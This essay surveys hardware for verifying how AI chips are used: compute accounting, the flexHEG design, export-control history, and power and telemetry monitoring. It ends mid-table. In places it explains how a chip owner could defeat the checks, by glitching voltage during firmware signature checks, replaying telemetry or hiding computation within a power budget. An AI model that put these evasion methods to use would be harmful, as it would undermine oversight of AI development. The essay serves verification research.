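# General-purpose verification hardware for AI chips

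## What does verification hardware for AI chips do?

Verification hardware for AI chips is equipment, built into the chips or fitted around them, that lets their owner prove to someone else, such as a regulator, a customer or a foreign government, what work the chips have done. The idea attracts interest because training the largest AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. This makes chips easier to find and count than code or data, which anyone can copy.

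Suppose two rival governments agree that no developer in either country will train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and total FLOP is a common measure of the computation used to train a model. A developer in the first country owns 20,000 AI chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses a round figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for NVIDIA's H100 chip. At that speed, the developer's chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, enough to exceed the limit, so the second government needs to know what the chips did. The developer could show this by handing over its code, training data and finished model, but that would give all three to a rival.

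With verification hardware, the developer could hand over signed totals instead. Suppose one training run took 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a second took 4 × 10²⁵, answering users' requests took 5 × 10²⁵, and the remaining capacity (about 1.3 × 10²⁵) went unused while chips were idle or waiting for data. These entries add up to the chips' full capacity, which leaves no room for a secret run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. The entries also have to show what each run started from. If the second run started from the first run's model, the two count as one run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer has broken the agreement. Even the separate totals can stay private, because the devices can combine them and report only that no run exceeded the limit.

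A trusted inspector could do the same job without new hardware, by looking at everything and reporting only the verdict. Within one country, a cloud provider might play that role. But Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that rival states may have no inspector they would all allow to look so deeply into their AI programmes. The hardware would take the inspector's place. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that simpler methods may make it unnecessary where states trust each other enough.

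### What a proof rests on

AI chips, also called accelerators, are chips such as GPUs built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Developers install thousands of them in data centres and connect them with very fast links. To train a model, developers start with random numbers, called weights, and adjust them repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. A large training run uses hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Running the trained model, called inference, means using the weights to compute an output from an input, such as a user's question. An observer outside the data centre learns little about what the chips are doing. Shavit notes that training a useful model and training a dangerous one can take the same hardware and differ at most in the code and the data.

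The prover is the party that makes a claim about its chips, and the verifier is the party that needs convincing. Shavit assumes a prover who might gain from cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. The verifier therefore can't trust any claim without evidence, which several standard computer security tools help provide.

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file of any size. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can give the verifier the hash of a dataset today without handing over the dataset. If an auditor examines the data a year later, they can use the hash to check whether it is the same data.

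The device also needs a digital signature to show where a hash came from. It holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing it requires the private key. As long as the private key never leaves the chip, a valid signature shows that the chip signed the message.

The verifier still has to know which program produced the message. Secure boot ensures that a chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs its components, starts only if the manufacturer has signed it, and rollback protection stops the owner from going back to an older version. Attestation builds on both by having the device sign a statement of its identity and the software it is running. Confidential computing, which chipmakers already sell, isolates and encrypts a workload and attests to the software that handles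 it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found many of the necessary features already on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA. Google, for instance, used such features to check remotely that nobody had compromised the chips in its data centres.

All of this is vulnerable to physical attack, because the prover owns the chip and can take it apart. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that the check passes anyway. CNAS warned that manufacturers do not typically design commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. A hostile government is such an attacker. Proposals for use between states therefore add a casing that reveals tampering or responds to it, and usually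 physical inspections.

### Proving and preventing

In the example above, the hardware only supplies evidence. If the developer breaks the limit, the second government finds out, and people decide how to respond. Enforcement hardware would instead stop the training run when it reached 10²⁶ FLOP. A cruder form of enforcement is offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it has a current licence from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version that manufacturers could deliver within a year as a firmware update to existing chips that have certain fairly common security features.

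The argument for enforcement is that detecting a violation helps only if someone can still do something about it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo discussed below, argues that penalties after the fact may be worthless if the violation itself leads to catastrophe. The argument against enforcement is that whoever writes the device's rules can easily restrict other people's computing from a distance. Petrie and colleagues argue that a device that can only verify gives states no coercive power that they did not already have.

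Enforcement also requires more of the casing than verification does. For verification, the casing only has to show evidence of tampering, because a developer that cheats but wants to look compliant must avoid leaving any. Such evidence doesn't deter a developer that has decided to abandon the agreement openly. Petrie and Aarne say that to hold such a developer to a promise about future work, the casing must permanently disable the accelerator before anyone can get around the checks.

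In practice the two functions can overlap. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator could renew a chip's licence only after auditors received evidence of compliant use. Neither the licence nor the evidence would block a particular training run on its own, but a developer that failed to produce the evidence would lose the use of its chips. A government can also order companies to supply proofs. It is useful to distinguish what the device itself can do to its owner from what other people can do with its output.

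### Two senses of "general-purpose"

Verification hardware can be general-purpose across regimes or across applications, and a device may manage one without the other.

A verification regime consists of a set of rules, the parties who must prove compliance, the parties who check it and the evidence the checkers accept. Hardware that is general across regimes would let different parties check different things. A regulator may want to know about every training run above some number of FLOP. An exporting country may want to know whether its chips are still where the buyer said they would be; *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a reliable location report would let owners show that nobody had diverted their chips to restricted users. For private parties, *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress,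 an American think tank, mentions that data-centre operators could prove that nobody has altered or sabotaged the workloads they host. Checkers also differ in whom they trust, so a domestic regulator may accept a manufacturer's signature that a rival government would reject.

Verification hardware is general across applications if it works whether the chips are used for training, deployment, scientific computing or military purposes. A location check works the same way whether the chip is training a model or forecasting the weather, but it verifies only where the chip is. Shavit's 2023 system records model weights, which a verifier could use to check rules about computation, training data, training methods or test performance, but it does not cover work such as climate simulation, which has no weights to record. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural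 network or doing an unrelated job, and concluded that a fraction of the chips would have to be exempt until someone found one. This seriously weakens any claim that a developer did not train a prohibited model, because the developer could have trained it on the exempt chips.

Petrie and colleagues describe all computing in the same terms: data goes in, a process transforms it, and different data comes out. Their proposed devices would produce receipts, which are signed records of what each device computed and from which inputs. Someone who runs only physics simulations could then combine a month of receipts into a statement that the chips did no AI work. If this can be made practical, it would cover far more kinds of work than a log of weights. It would still not reveal what people do with the results, and better chips won't change that. When a model searches a computer system for vulnerabilities,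 the computation may be identical whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

### How the idea developed

Shavit's March 2023 proposal covered only training. A chip's firmware would briefly pause the chip's work at random moments, copy the weights in memory and store a hash of the copy. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in false weights just before each one. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask for the transcript behind each one. The inspectors and the developer would then test together whether that transcript leads to the hashed weights.

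Random sampling keeps the workload manageable. If 1% of a developer's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run, 230 random inspections have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them (0.99²³⁰ is roughly 0.1). Shavit's full calculation also accounts for the length of the run and how often snapshots are taken. For a developer with 100,000 H100s, a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP requires about 60 inspections a year. Catching a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP), requires about 24,000. The method therefore suits rules about the very largest models, because the number of inspections needed rises quickly for smaller runs.

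Two American reports from January 2024 considered such hardware for immediate use in export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad. CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware, software and, where required, licence were up to date. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to achieve this, and expected that the same hardware could later support international agreements. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), from the policy research organisation RAND, examined technical features that might justify exempting chips from the controls. It discussed offline licensing and a "fixed set", which restricts the clusters that chips can form.

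David "davidad" Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposed something more ambitious, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In his original concept, several states would agree on a set of rules and each chip would enforce them by itself. Chips would not report to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The August 2024 memo required that nobody be able to bypass the check by technical means and still have a usable chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules "without retooling the hardware". The concept's backers believed they could show compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report from the same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described the design as an extended form of confidential computing. They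 also mentioned work on a proof of concept for under $5,000 a unit, which they did not expect to meet all of their own security requirements.

The memo said the hardware would remove the need for chip registries and human inspections. In the three-part 2025 report commissioned by ARIA, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, considered the original vision probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough to check them automatically. Early versions would also need occasional inspections because nobody could justify assuming a new device was flawless, and inspectors need a list of who owns which chips and where they are. The report kept automatic enforcement as one option and presented verification without enforcement as a major alternative.

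The current flexHEG design puts an accelerator and its memory inside a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small programmable processor that sits between the accelerator and the outside world. The guarantee processor observes the data and instructions that pass through it, checks claims about them, and signs and encrypts the results. Processors in different devices can exchange receipts, so a claim can cover a training run spread over thousands of chips. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and, in some versions, permanently disables the accelerator. Authorised parties can update the checks, and the owner or a group of states can add rules that the device enforces. The designers want everyone involved to be able to inspect the hardware and code, but a rival state would need further assurance. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security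 Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also call for international oversight of the factories and a registry of relevant chips, since even a perfect device can't verify how undeclared chips are used.

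## Why build one mechanism for many agreements instead of one for each?

A government that wants to limit training runs could ask chipmakers for a device that only counts FLOP. If it later wanted to know where the chips were, it could ask for a second device. Or it could ask for a single programmable device that can run new checks when the rules change. Supporters of this approach argue that hardware takes years to replace, that nobody knows which rules governments will want in the meantime, and that several agreements can share the cost of development. Critics answer that a programmable device is harder to build and trust.

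### Chips change more slowly than rules

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in verification hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace chips without it in frontier AI development. Engineers would first have to add the hardware to all the leading accelerator designs, which might take 1 to 4 years. Petrie and Aarne call this a rough estimate because NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules. Some of the sources they cite say that a major change takes three years from design to release. After the launch, the previous generation would remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

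The timeline starts when the manufacturer begins work. If every leading manufacturer began in January 2027, the older chips would stop being used for frontier development some time between late 2030 and late 2034.

The displacement figure depends on how quickly developers buy new chips. It uses data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, which found that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. If that growth continued and every chip sold after the launch carried the new hardware, the older chips' share of the total would fall to about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 (1/2.3²·⁷ and 1/2.3³·⁹). In practice the share would fall more slowly, because manufacturers keep selling old designs for a while.

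Petrie and Aarne note that slower growth would lengthen their estimate. There is little sign of a slowdown so far. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. But the estimate covers only the frontier. Old chips keep working after the leading developers have moved on, so a rule about smaller models would need a longer wait or another way to cover those chips.

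Fitting hardware to existing chips or updating their firmware is quicker than building the hardware into new chips, but less secure. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, the date of the report, chips with built-in hardware would not have replaced the others before the end of 2028, so the 2027 target depended on the quicker methods.

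It is unclear what the hardware will need to check. Petrie and colleagues discuss several dangers that call for quite different rules. If the worry is that terrorists will obtain chips, governments will want to know where the chips are. If the worry is that developers will lose control of a very capable model, governments may want to cap training or require a test. If the worry is that one state will race ahead of the others, they may want large training runs to need several states' approval. Petrie and colleagues describe all of these risks as speculative to various degrees. Anyone who commits to a narrow device now is guessing which of them will matter in the 2030s.

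A device that only counts FLOP could handle some of this uncertainty, provided the authorised parties can change the limit. Algorithms improve, so a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP allows more capable models each year, and Aarne and Petrie expect states to keep renegotiating their thresholds. A more general device becomes important when the people who wrote a rule discover that it measures the wrong thing. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* therefore called for a processor that could run general-purpose programs and take in many kinds of information about the code and its context.

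### Measuring the wrong thing

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department introduced export controls on sales to China of chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made some sense, because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results. But a chip that missed either condition fell outside the rule, so NVIDIA lowered the link speed of its A100 and H100 chips to 400 gigabytes per second, left their computing speed for AI work almost unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800.

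Lowering the link-speed threshold would not have helped much, since NVIDIA could have slowed the links again. In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed condition and set limits on total processing performance and performance per unit of chip area. These limits covered the A800 and H800.

This was a legal rule about which chips companies could sell, and officials rewrote it in a year. If the US had instead relied on a device in each chip that could measure only link speed, changing it would have been subject to the lead times above. The comparison is imperfect because nobody proposed such a device, but the case shows that a reasonable technical choice can fail within months once a well-resourced company has a reason to design around it.

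Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic, and take the same episode as evidence that imperfect thresholds can still work. They say the 2023 definition appears to have covered the relevant chips, since buyers turned from legal workarounds to widespread smuggling. That reading is a little generous, because NVIDIA had by then designed another chip for China, the H20, that stayed within the 2023 limits. It computed much more slowly but had very fast memory, which is useful for inference. The government began to require a licence for the H20 as well in April 2025, the month of their report. And if smuggling is now the main problem, the useful thing to verify is a chip's location, which neither definition covered.

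The US rules changed direction several times in the year from January 2025:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Framework extended the controls on chips and added controls on the weights of advanced models |
| April 2025 | The government required a licence for sales of the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Framework and would not enforce it |
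| August 2025 | The government agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department began to judge applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal |

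The Framework matters most here because it would have created demand for verification hardware. Petrie and colleagues write that, from 2026, it would have required certain data centres abroad to stop even their own employees from copying the weights of controlled models. They suggested that regulators could build on such requirements by asking for location checks and for chips that wipe their memory if seized. The Framework lasted four months, but by Petrie and Aarne's most optimistic estimate, a manufacturer that began designing for it on the day of its release would have needed until at least January 2026 to finish.

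This record supports adaptable hardware, but less strongly than the number of changes suggests. Several of the changes concerned who could buy a chip and what the government would earn from the sale, and no device on a chip would have helped with those. The changes also weaken the flexHEG plan, which relied on export controls as one of its two main sources of demand.

### NVIDIA's mining limiter

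NVIDIA has also built a narrow restriction into its own products. In 2021, cryptocurrency miners, who earn money by computing enormous numbers of hashes, were buying up graphics cards that NVIDIA had designed for games. NVIDIA responded with versions of most of its RTX 3000 cards that mined Ethereum and similar cryptocurrencies more slowly but still ran games at full speed.

The limiter did not work for long. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* recounts that NVIDIA once published the wrong driver, which briefly gave everyone full mining speed. Mining software later recovered about 70% of the speed. In May 2022, the mining software company NiceHash announced that it could fully unlock some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed,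 enabling full mining performance* reports that several outlets tested the software and confirmed that it worked. On the RTX 3080 Ti, speed rose from 85–88 million hashes per second to 117 million, although some owners of other cards saw no improvement.

The limiter failed mostly because its security was weak. A general device with equally weak protection would have failed too, and probably faster, since more people would have had a reason to attack it. The limiter's later removal had more to do with its narrow purpose. In September 2022, about 16 months after NVIDIA had extended the limiter across its range of cards, Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining, and the limiter lost its main purpose. NVIDIA removed it the following month with a driver update, which it could do cheaply because the limiter depended on software. A dedicated circuit would have stayed in every card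 for the life of the card.

### Sharing the bill

A second agreement could reuse much of the work in Petrie and Aarne's plan for an outside research project, which they expect to cost $10 million to $100 million. They allow 2 to 10 person-years for a tamper-evident casing, 12 to 44 for the guarantee processor, and about 24 for software that records what the accelerators computed and checks that the record is accurate. Any agreement could use these parts, which total about 38 to 78 person-years. Checks for particular rules would take additional work, about 4 person-years for basic ones, such as counting FLOP or linked accelerators, and 10 or more to explore harder ones, such as recognising reinforcement learning.

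On these figures, writing a new check costs far less than building the device that runs it. But a narrow device could leave out some of the shared parts. One that only enforced a licence, for example, would not need the recording software and could use a simpler processor. The first narrow device should therefore cost less than the first general one, and the general one starts to save money with the second or third agreement. The figures exclude maintenance. Petrie and colleagues concede that adapting the checks as AI technology changes may be slow and expensive, but hope that AI programming tools will reduce the cost.

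Chip owners have their own limits on added cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers might tolerate a 1–2% increase in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. If each narrow device added 2%, three of them would exceed the 5% that regulated companies might tolerate.

Some of the money for this hardware could come from companies that have no interest in treaties. A trained model's weights are among a developer's most valuable property, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers therefore want chips that encrypt the weights and release them only to approved software. Such chips need the same keys, encryption and attestation as a verification device. Petrie and colleagues noted in 2025 that NVIDIA planned to extend confidential computing to workloads spread over several GPUs, and that Amazon was developing network cards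 to encrypt all traffic between its servers. Petrie and colleagues imagine an early verification system that combines such features, with a network card acting as the guarantee processor for a whole server and with locks, seals and cameras as protection.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) also sees many sources of demand for verification. It compares AI to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers couldn't reliably tell how far a car had travelled. Developers want to prove claims about their models, and customers want to know that they are getting the model they paid for. IFP wants the hardware to support "a wide range of verification regimes across diverse AI applications". But it doubts that the market will produce such hardware on its own, because no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. It proposes a three-year research programme, with about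 $30 million of public or private funding, to produce a mature prototype and open specifications for industry to take over.

These positions are compatible if companies will pay for the parts but not for putting them together. The parts they pay for may also not be secure enough. Aarne and Petrie warn that chipmakers assume weaker attackers and rush their products to market, and that buyers struggle to judge the security of what they buy. Companies may pay for much of the encryption and signing hardware, but states would probably have to pay for a casing that another state would trust.

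### What a narrow device does better

Narrow devices could be ready sooner. The 2024 proposal for firmware-based licensing estimates that its scheme would take about a year on suitable chips, while Petrie and colleagues say flexHEG is technically ambitious and could take several years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on offline licensing and fixed-set limits on clusters alongside flexHEG. These would reduce risk in the near term, and engineers could later build them into the general device. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG may arrive too late, but they still consider the research worth funding because even a few trusted prototypes would let states test each other's models.

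A simple device is also easier to check for hidden functions, a problem arms-control researchers have worked on for decades. When a state agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one. They could do this by measuring its gamma radiation, but a full measurement would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, processes it internally and displays only "pass" or "fail". The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspectors must be sure that the host has not rigged it. Verification hardware for AI must meet the same demands, because it also has to turn secret data into a short answer that two suspicious parties will accept.

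*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted information barrier. Most of the projects it reviewed treated simplicity as a way to build confidence, but most ended up with complicated machines. One American system used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine the results, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP.

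Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, for their warhead inspection system. The computer's 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions, and hobbyists have mapped its entire circuit. Such a limited machine has little room for hidden functions. The processor was also designed in the 1970s, so its designers could not have planted a backdoor to defeat an inspection system that did not exist yet.

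The device first records the gamma rays from an object that both sides accept as genuine. It then measures the object under inspection, sorts the readings into 12 energy bands and computes

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count in band i for the inspected object and Tᵢ is the count for the genuine one. A small χ² means that the two objects look alike, and the two sides agree in advance how large it may be. Kütt and Glaser took 150 measurements of a matching radioactive source and 150 of one with a little caesium added. The scores fell into two clearly separate groups, and each measurement took two to three minutes. The whole program was about 4,000 bytes long. These were laboratory sources, though, and the experiment could not show whether a nuclear state would let the device near a real warhead.

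Kütt and Glaser's work supports simple hardware more than single-purpose hardware. They used an Apple IIe, a general-purpose computer that people bought for games and spreadsheets, and they mention a single-purpose machine built around the same sort of processor only as a possible next step. Their argument for trusting an old processor depends on it being general-purpose, because a chip made specially for inspections would give someone a reason to tamper with the design.

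But AI hardware handles far more data than the Apple IIe, which could read at most about 20,000 gamma rays per second, at one byte each. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor on a network card that carries up to 100 gigabytes per second, five million times as much. Even if the processor samples only a small part of this traffic, it has to be far more complex than a 6502. They would also like it to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. A narrow licensing device might only have to check a short signed message every few months, so it could be very simple. This seems to be the best reason to prefer one.

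Petrie and Aarne reply that the guarantee processor should be compared with the accelerator. The guarantee processor would be smaller and simpler, and its speed would matter less. Its designers could also publish everything about it without giving away trade secrets. Auditors could then compare scans of randomly chosen finished chips with the published design. Another option is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and use the majority result, so that one corrupt manufacturer could not determine the outcome.

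The reply is convincing against some narrow devices. A licensing scheme in existing firmware does one small job, but it runs on a proprietary chip that a rival state cannot fully inspect. The rival may therefore have to take more on trust than it would with a separate, open processor that does many jobs. A narrow device used between hostile states would also need much the same casing as a general one, and Aarne and Petrie consider physical defences harder to verify than chip logic or software.

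A general-purpose device is harder to audit after installation because updates can change what it does. Auditors can examine a fixed circuit once and know everything it will ever do, as long as nobody tampers with it. With a programmable device, they also have to examine every update, and some parties may refuse the device because of what a future update could make it do.

### An illustration

A made-up example can show how much refusal would matter. Suppose builders must choose their hardware before they know which one of six equally likely verification regimes will be needed. A narrow device costs 1 unit and covers one regime, while a general device costs 3 units and covers four.

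With a budget of 3 units, the builders can make either three narrow devices, which cover 3/6 (half) of the possibilities, or one general device, which covers 4/6 (two thirds). Suppose the parties would accept any of the narrow devices but, with probability q, would refuse the general one because it is general. The general device is then useful with probability (1 − q) × 2/3. This equals 1/2 when q is 1/4, so the narrow devices are the better choice if the chance of refusal is higher than one in four.

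Whether the general device is worth building depends on its cost. If it costs c times as much as a narrow device, the same money buys c narrow devices, and the two options break even when the probability of refusal is q = 1 − c/4. If c is 2, the general device is worth building unless refusal is more likely than not. If c is 4, four narrow devices cover just as much, and nobody has a reason to refuse them.

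A general device that arrives too late has the same effect as one that is refused. Suppose there is a 1/8 chance of refusal and an independent 1/8 chance that the regime is needed after the narrow devices are ready but before the general one is. The general device's coverage then falls to 7/8 × 7/8 × 2/3, or about 0.51, and it loses almost all of its advantage over the narrow devices.

The choice also depends on how uncertain the builders are. Suppose they are 90% sure that the regime will be one of three, and three others share the remaining 10% equally. Three narrow devices would cover 90% of the probability. A general device that covers the same three regimes and one more would cover about 93%, but a 4% risk of refusal would be enough to make it the worse choice.

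This argument assumes that the builders cannot wait for an agreement before they start. If they could produce a secure narrow device within a year of signing, they could find out which regime was needed and spend 1 unit on the right one. Firmware might be ready that quickly, at least on suitable chips whose owner is unlikely to attack them physically. Rival states would want new hardware and a casing they can trust, so the builders would have to start years before they knew the rules.

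## What must the hardware see and control?

A device's position in the computer limits which rules it can check. Builders who start before they know the rules can update the device's software later, but they can't easily move the device. For example, a device that only measures a chip's electricity use will never show which data a model was trained on, however good its software becomes.

In the opening example, the developer's two training runs broke the agreement only if one started from the model the other produced. An electricity meter would show two periods of training in either case. To tell the cases apart, a device has to follow the model from one run to the next, which requires access to the data.

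### Sources of evidence

Petrie and Aarne discuss five sources of evidence about an accelerator's work:

| Source | What it can reveal | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The weights and other data in use, and so the model's architecture | The reading may pass through parts that the owner controls |
| Instructions | The operations that software asks the accelerator to perform | The accelerator may do something else |
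| Network traffic | Which accelerators work together and what data they exchange | Data may travel by another route |
| Performance counters | Totals such as FLOP and memory use | The owner's software may invent or replay the readings |
| Power use | The broad type of work | Different work can use the same energy |

Reading a chip's memory reveals the most about what the chip is doing. NVIDIA lets other devices read its accelerators' memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might forge readings that pass through several components on the way. When they wrote in 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing, which protects a developer's secrets, also blocked these reads, so it would have needed changes before a separate device could check the memory.

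Verification hardware works best when it can see both the instructions each accelerator runs and the network traffic between accelerators. In a large training run, each accelerator spends most of its time multiplying matrices, as it would in many other jobs. The traffic shows how the accelerators' separate computations fit together.

Reading performance counters adds little to a job's running time if the verifier can accept coarse information. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second apart from each chip, such as its power, temperature and memory use. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine NVIDIA GPU models. Reading more detailed counters slows the job far more. Rahman and Tajdari report that an earlier system, which read them through NVIDIA's profiling tool, added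 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. That tool is for debugging, and a manufacturer could presumably build something faster.

The 98.2% figure applies only if nobody has altered the readings. A chip's owner who controls the software that reports them can replay readings recorded during permitted work while the chip does something else. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their method needs hardware to protect the readings if the owner is under suspicion.

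### What a power meter can and cannot show

The verifier can avoid this problem by owning the sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. From five-second recordings, their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. It recognized training mostly by the weight update at the end of each step. Most attempts to disguise training failed, although one kind often succeeded until Gargiulo and Kulp added another test.

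The verifier can also record what permitted work looks like and raise an alarm at anything different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with a small language model. The monitor caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, usually within a few seconds. But if the owner secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal. It then missed hidden training without raising false alarms that might have warned the verifier.

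Power is much worse at showing how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much undeclared work could escape a perfect meter. The energy cost of an operation varies with the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage. Suppose the declared work consists of C operations, each costing between r_low and r_high, and a hidden operation costs at least r_hidden. The verifier has to accept a total of r_high × C, because honest work might use that much. A developer that does the declared work as cheaply as possible can spend the difference on up to

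(r_high − r_low) × C / r_hidden

hidden operations, plus a few more if it saves energy on cooling and other overheads. If declared operations cost between 1 and 1.5 units of energy and hidden ones cost 1, the developer can hide half as much work as it declares. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

For NVIDIA's A100, Kimpson and colleagues put the upper bound on hidden computation at 1.16 times what the chip could compute at full speed in the declared number format, which is hardly a limit. They assumed the worst case for every unknown at once, so a real cheat might not reach that bound. Still, a schedule that matched the energy use of honest work could hide at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The upper bound fell to 0.059 under the strictest extra conditions, such as letting the verifier rerun the declared work.

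The developer in the opening example had enough chips for 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If the same fractions held for its H100s, it could hide about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 0.41, or 10²⁵ FLOP at 0.059. A power meter would therefore be better suited to enforcing a ban on training models with certain chips than a rule about the size of a training run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power (2026)* extends the first use to a meter for a whole data centre, but its evidence comes from simulated power use.

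Petrie and Aarne would combine several sources, because a cheater would then have to make them all agree. They also prefer sources that look similar across different chips. The telemetry results suggest that this similarity can be hard to find. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their software on one data-centre GPU and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%. But when they trained it on consumer cards and tested it on data-centre chips, accuracy was often below 50%, even though all the chips came from NVIDIA.

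### The guarantee processor

To turn these measurements into signed answers, the guarantee processor has to run general-purpose programs. It also needs:

- a reliable clock, to check rules about speed or expiry dates;
- secret keys, to sign its answers and prove which device they came from;
- a source of random numbers, to create new keys and to choose checks that the owner can't predict;
- protected storage for its logs, ideally enough for several months;
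- a secure update process that accepts new software only when the right parties have signed it.

Petrie and Aarne would like the signatures to withstand future quantum computers. The processor must also perform its cryptography without revealing the keys through its timing or power use. The current probe is useful to a verifier because of the same sort of leakage.

Existing security processors could meet a minimal version of these requirements, and some of their designs are open source. Speed is the harder requirement. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to match one of a Blackwell chip's 192 processing units, which would let it repeat about 0.5% of the chip's work and compare the results. The owner doesn't know which results the processor will choose. If each result has an independent 1/192 chance of being checked, the chance that 1,000 false results all go unchecked is only about 0.5% ((191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰).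 A single false result would almost always go unchecked, so these checks are useful for rules that a developer can break only by lying many times.

To enforce a rule, the processor must also be able to stop the accelerator or withhold its data. The requirements Dalrymple (2025) set out in his talk *flexHEG* would let governments stop certain computations under openly disclosed policies, but no future update could let them secretly read or alter the owner's data. He also wanted the device to work behind a data diode, a one-way link that lets rules in but nothing out.

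A one-way link suits enforcement better than verification, because a device can stop a forbidden training run without telling anyone, but it has to send a proof to the verifier for the proof to be useful. For verification, the designers have to allow at least a short message out and convince the owner that it contains only the proof.

### Putting the device in the way

A processor that reads an accelerator's measurements from outside its data path depends on those measurements being genuine. Petrie and Aarne's strongest design avoids much of this dependence by adding an interlock, a component on the only path into and out of the accelerator. The interlock can read, encrypt or block any data that passes through it.

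The interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box. Establishing where a model came from requires only a record of which data entered the chip, which data left it and which other devices exchanged data with it, not details of its circuit layout. This would make the design easier to move from an NVIDIA chip to a Google one, and manufacturers would have to reveal less about their products.

However, the data entering and leaving an accelerator doesn't show how much computation it did. An accelerator could receive a small file, compute for a month and return another small file. To count FLOP, Petrie and Aarne's design still needs performance counters, the accelerator's instructions, power use or some other internal evidence. The part that tracks data could be adapted to other chip types fairly easily, but the part that counts operations might need new work for each one.

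The interlock also has to keep up with the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne give these rough speeds for an H100:

| Connection | What it links | Gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
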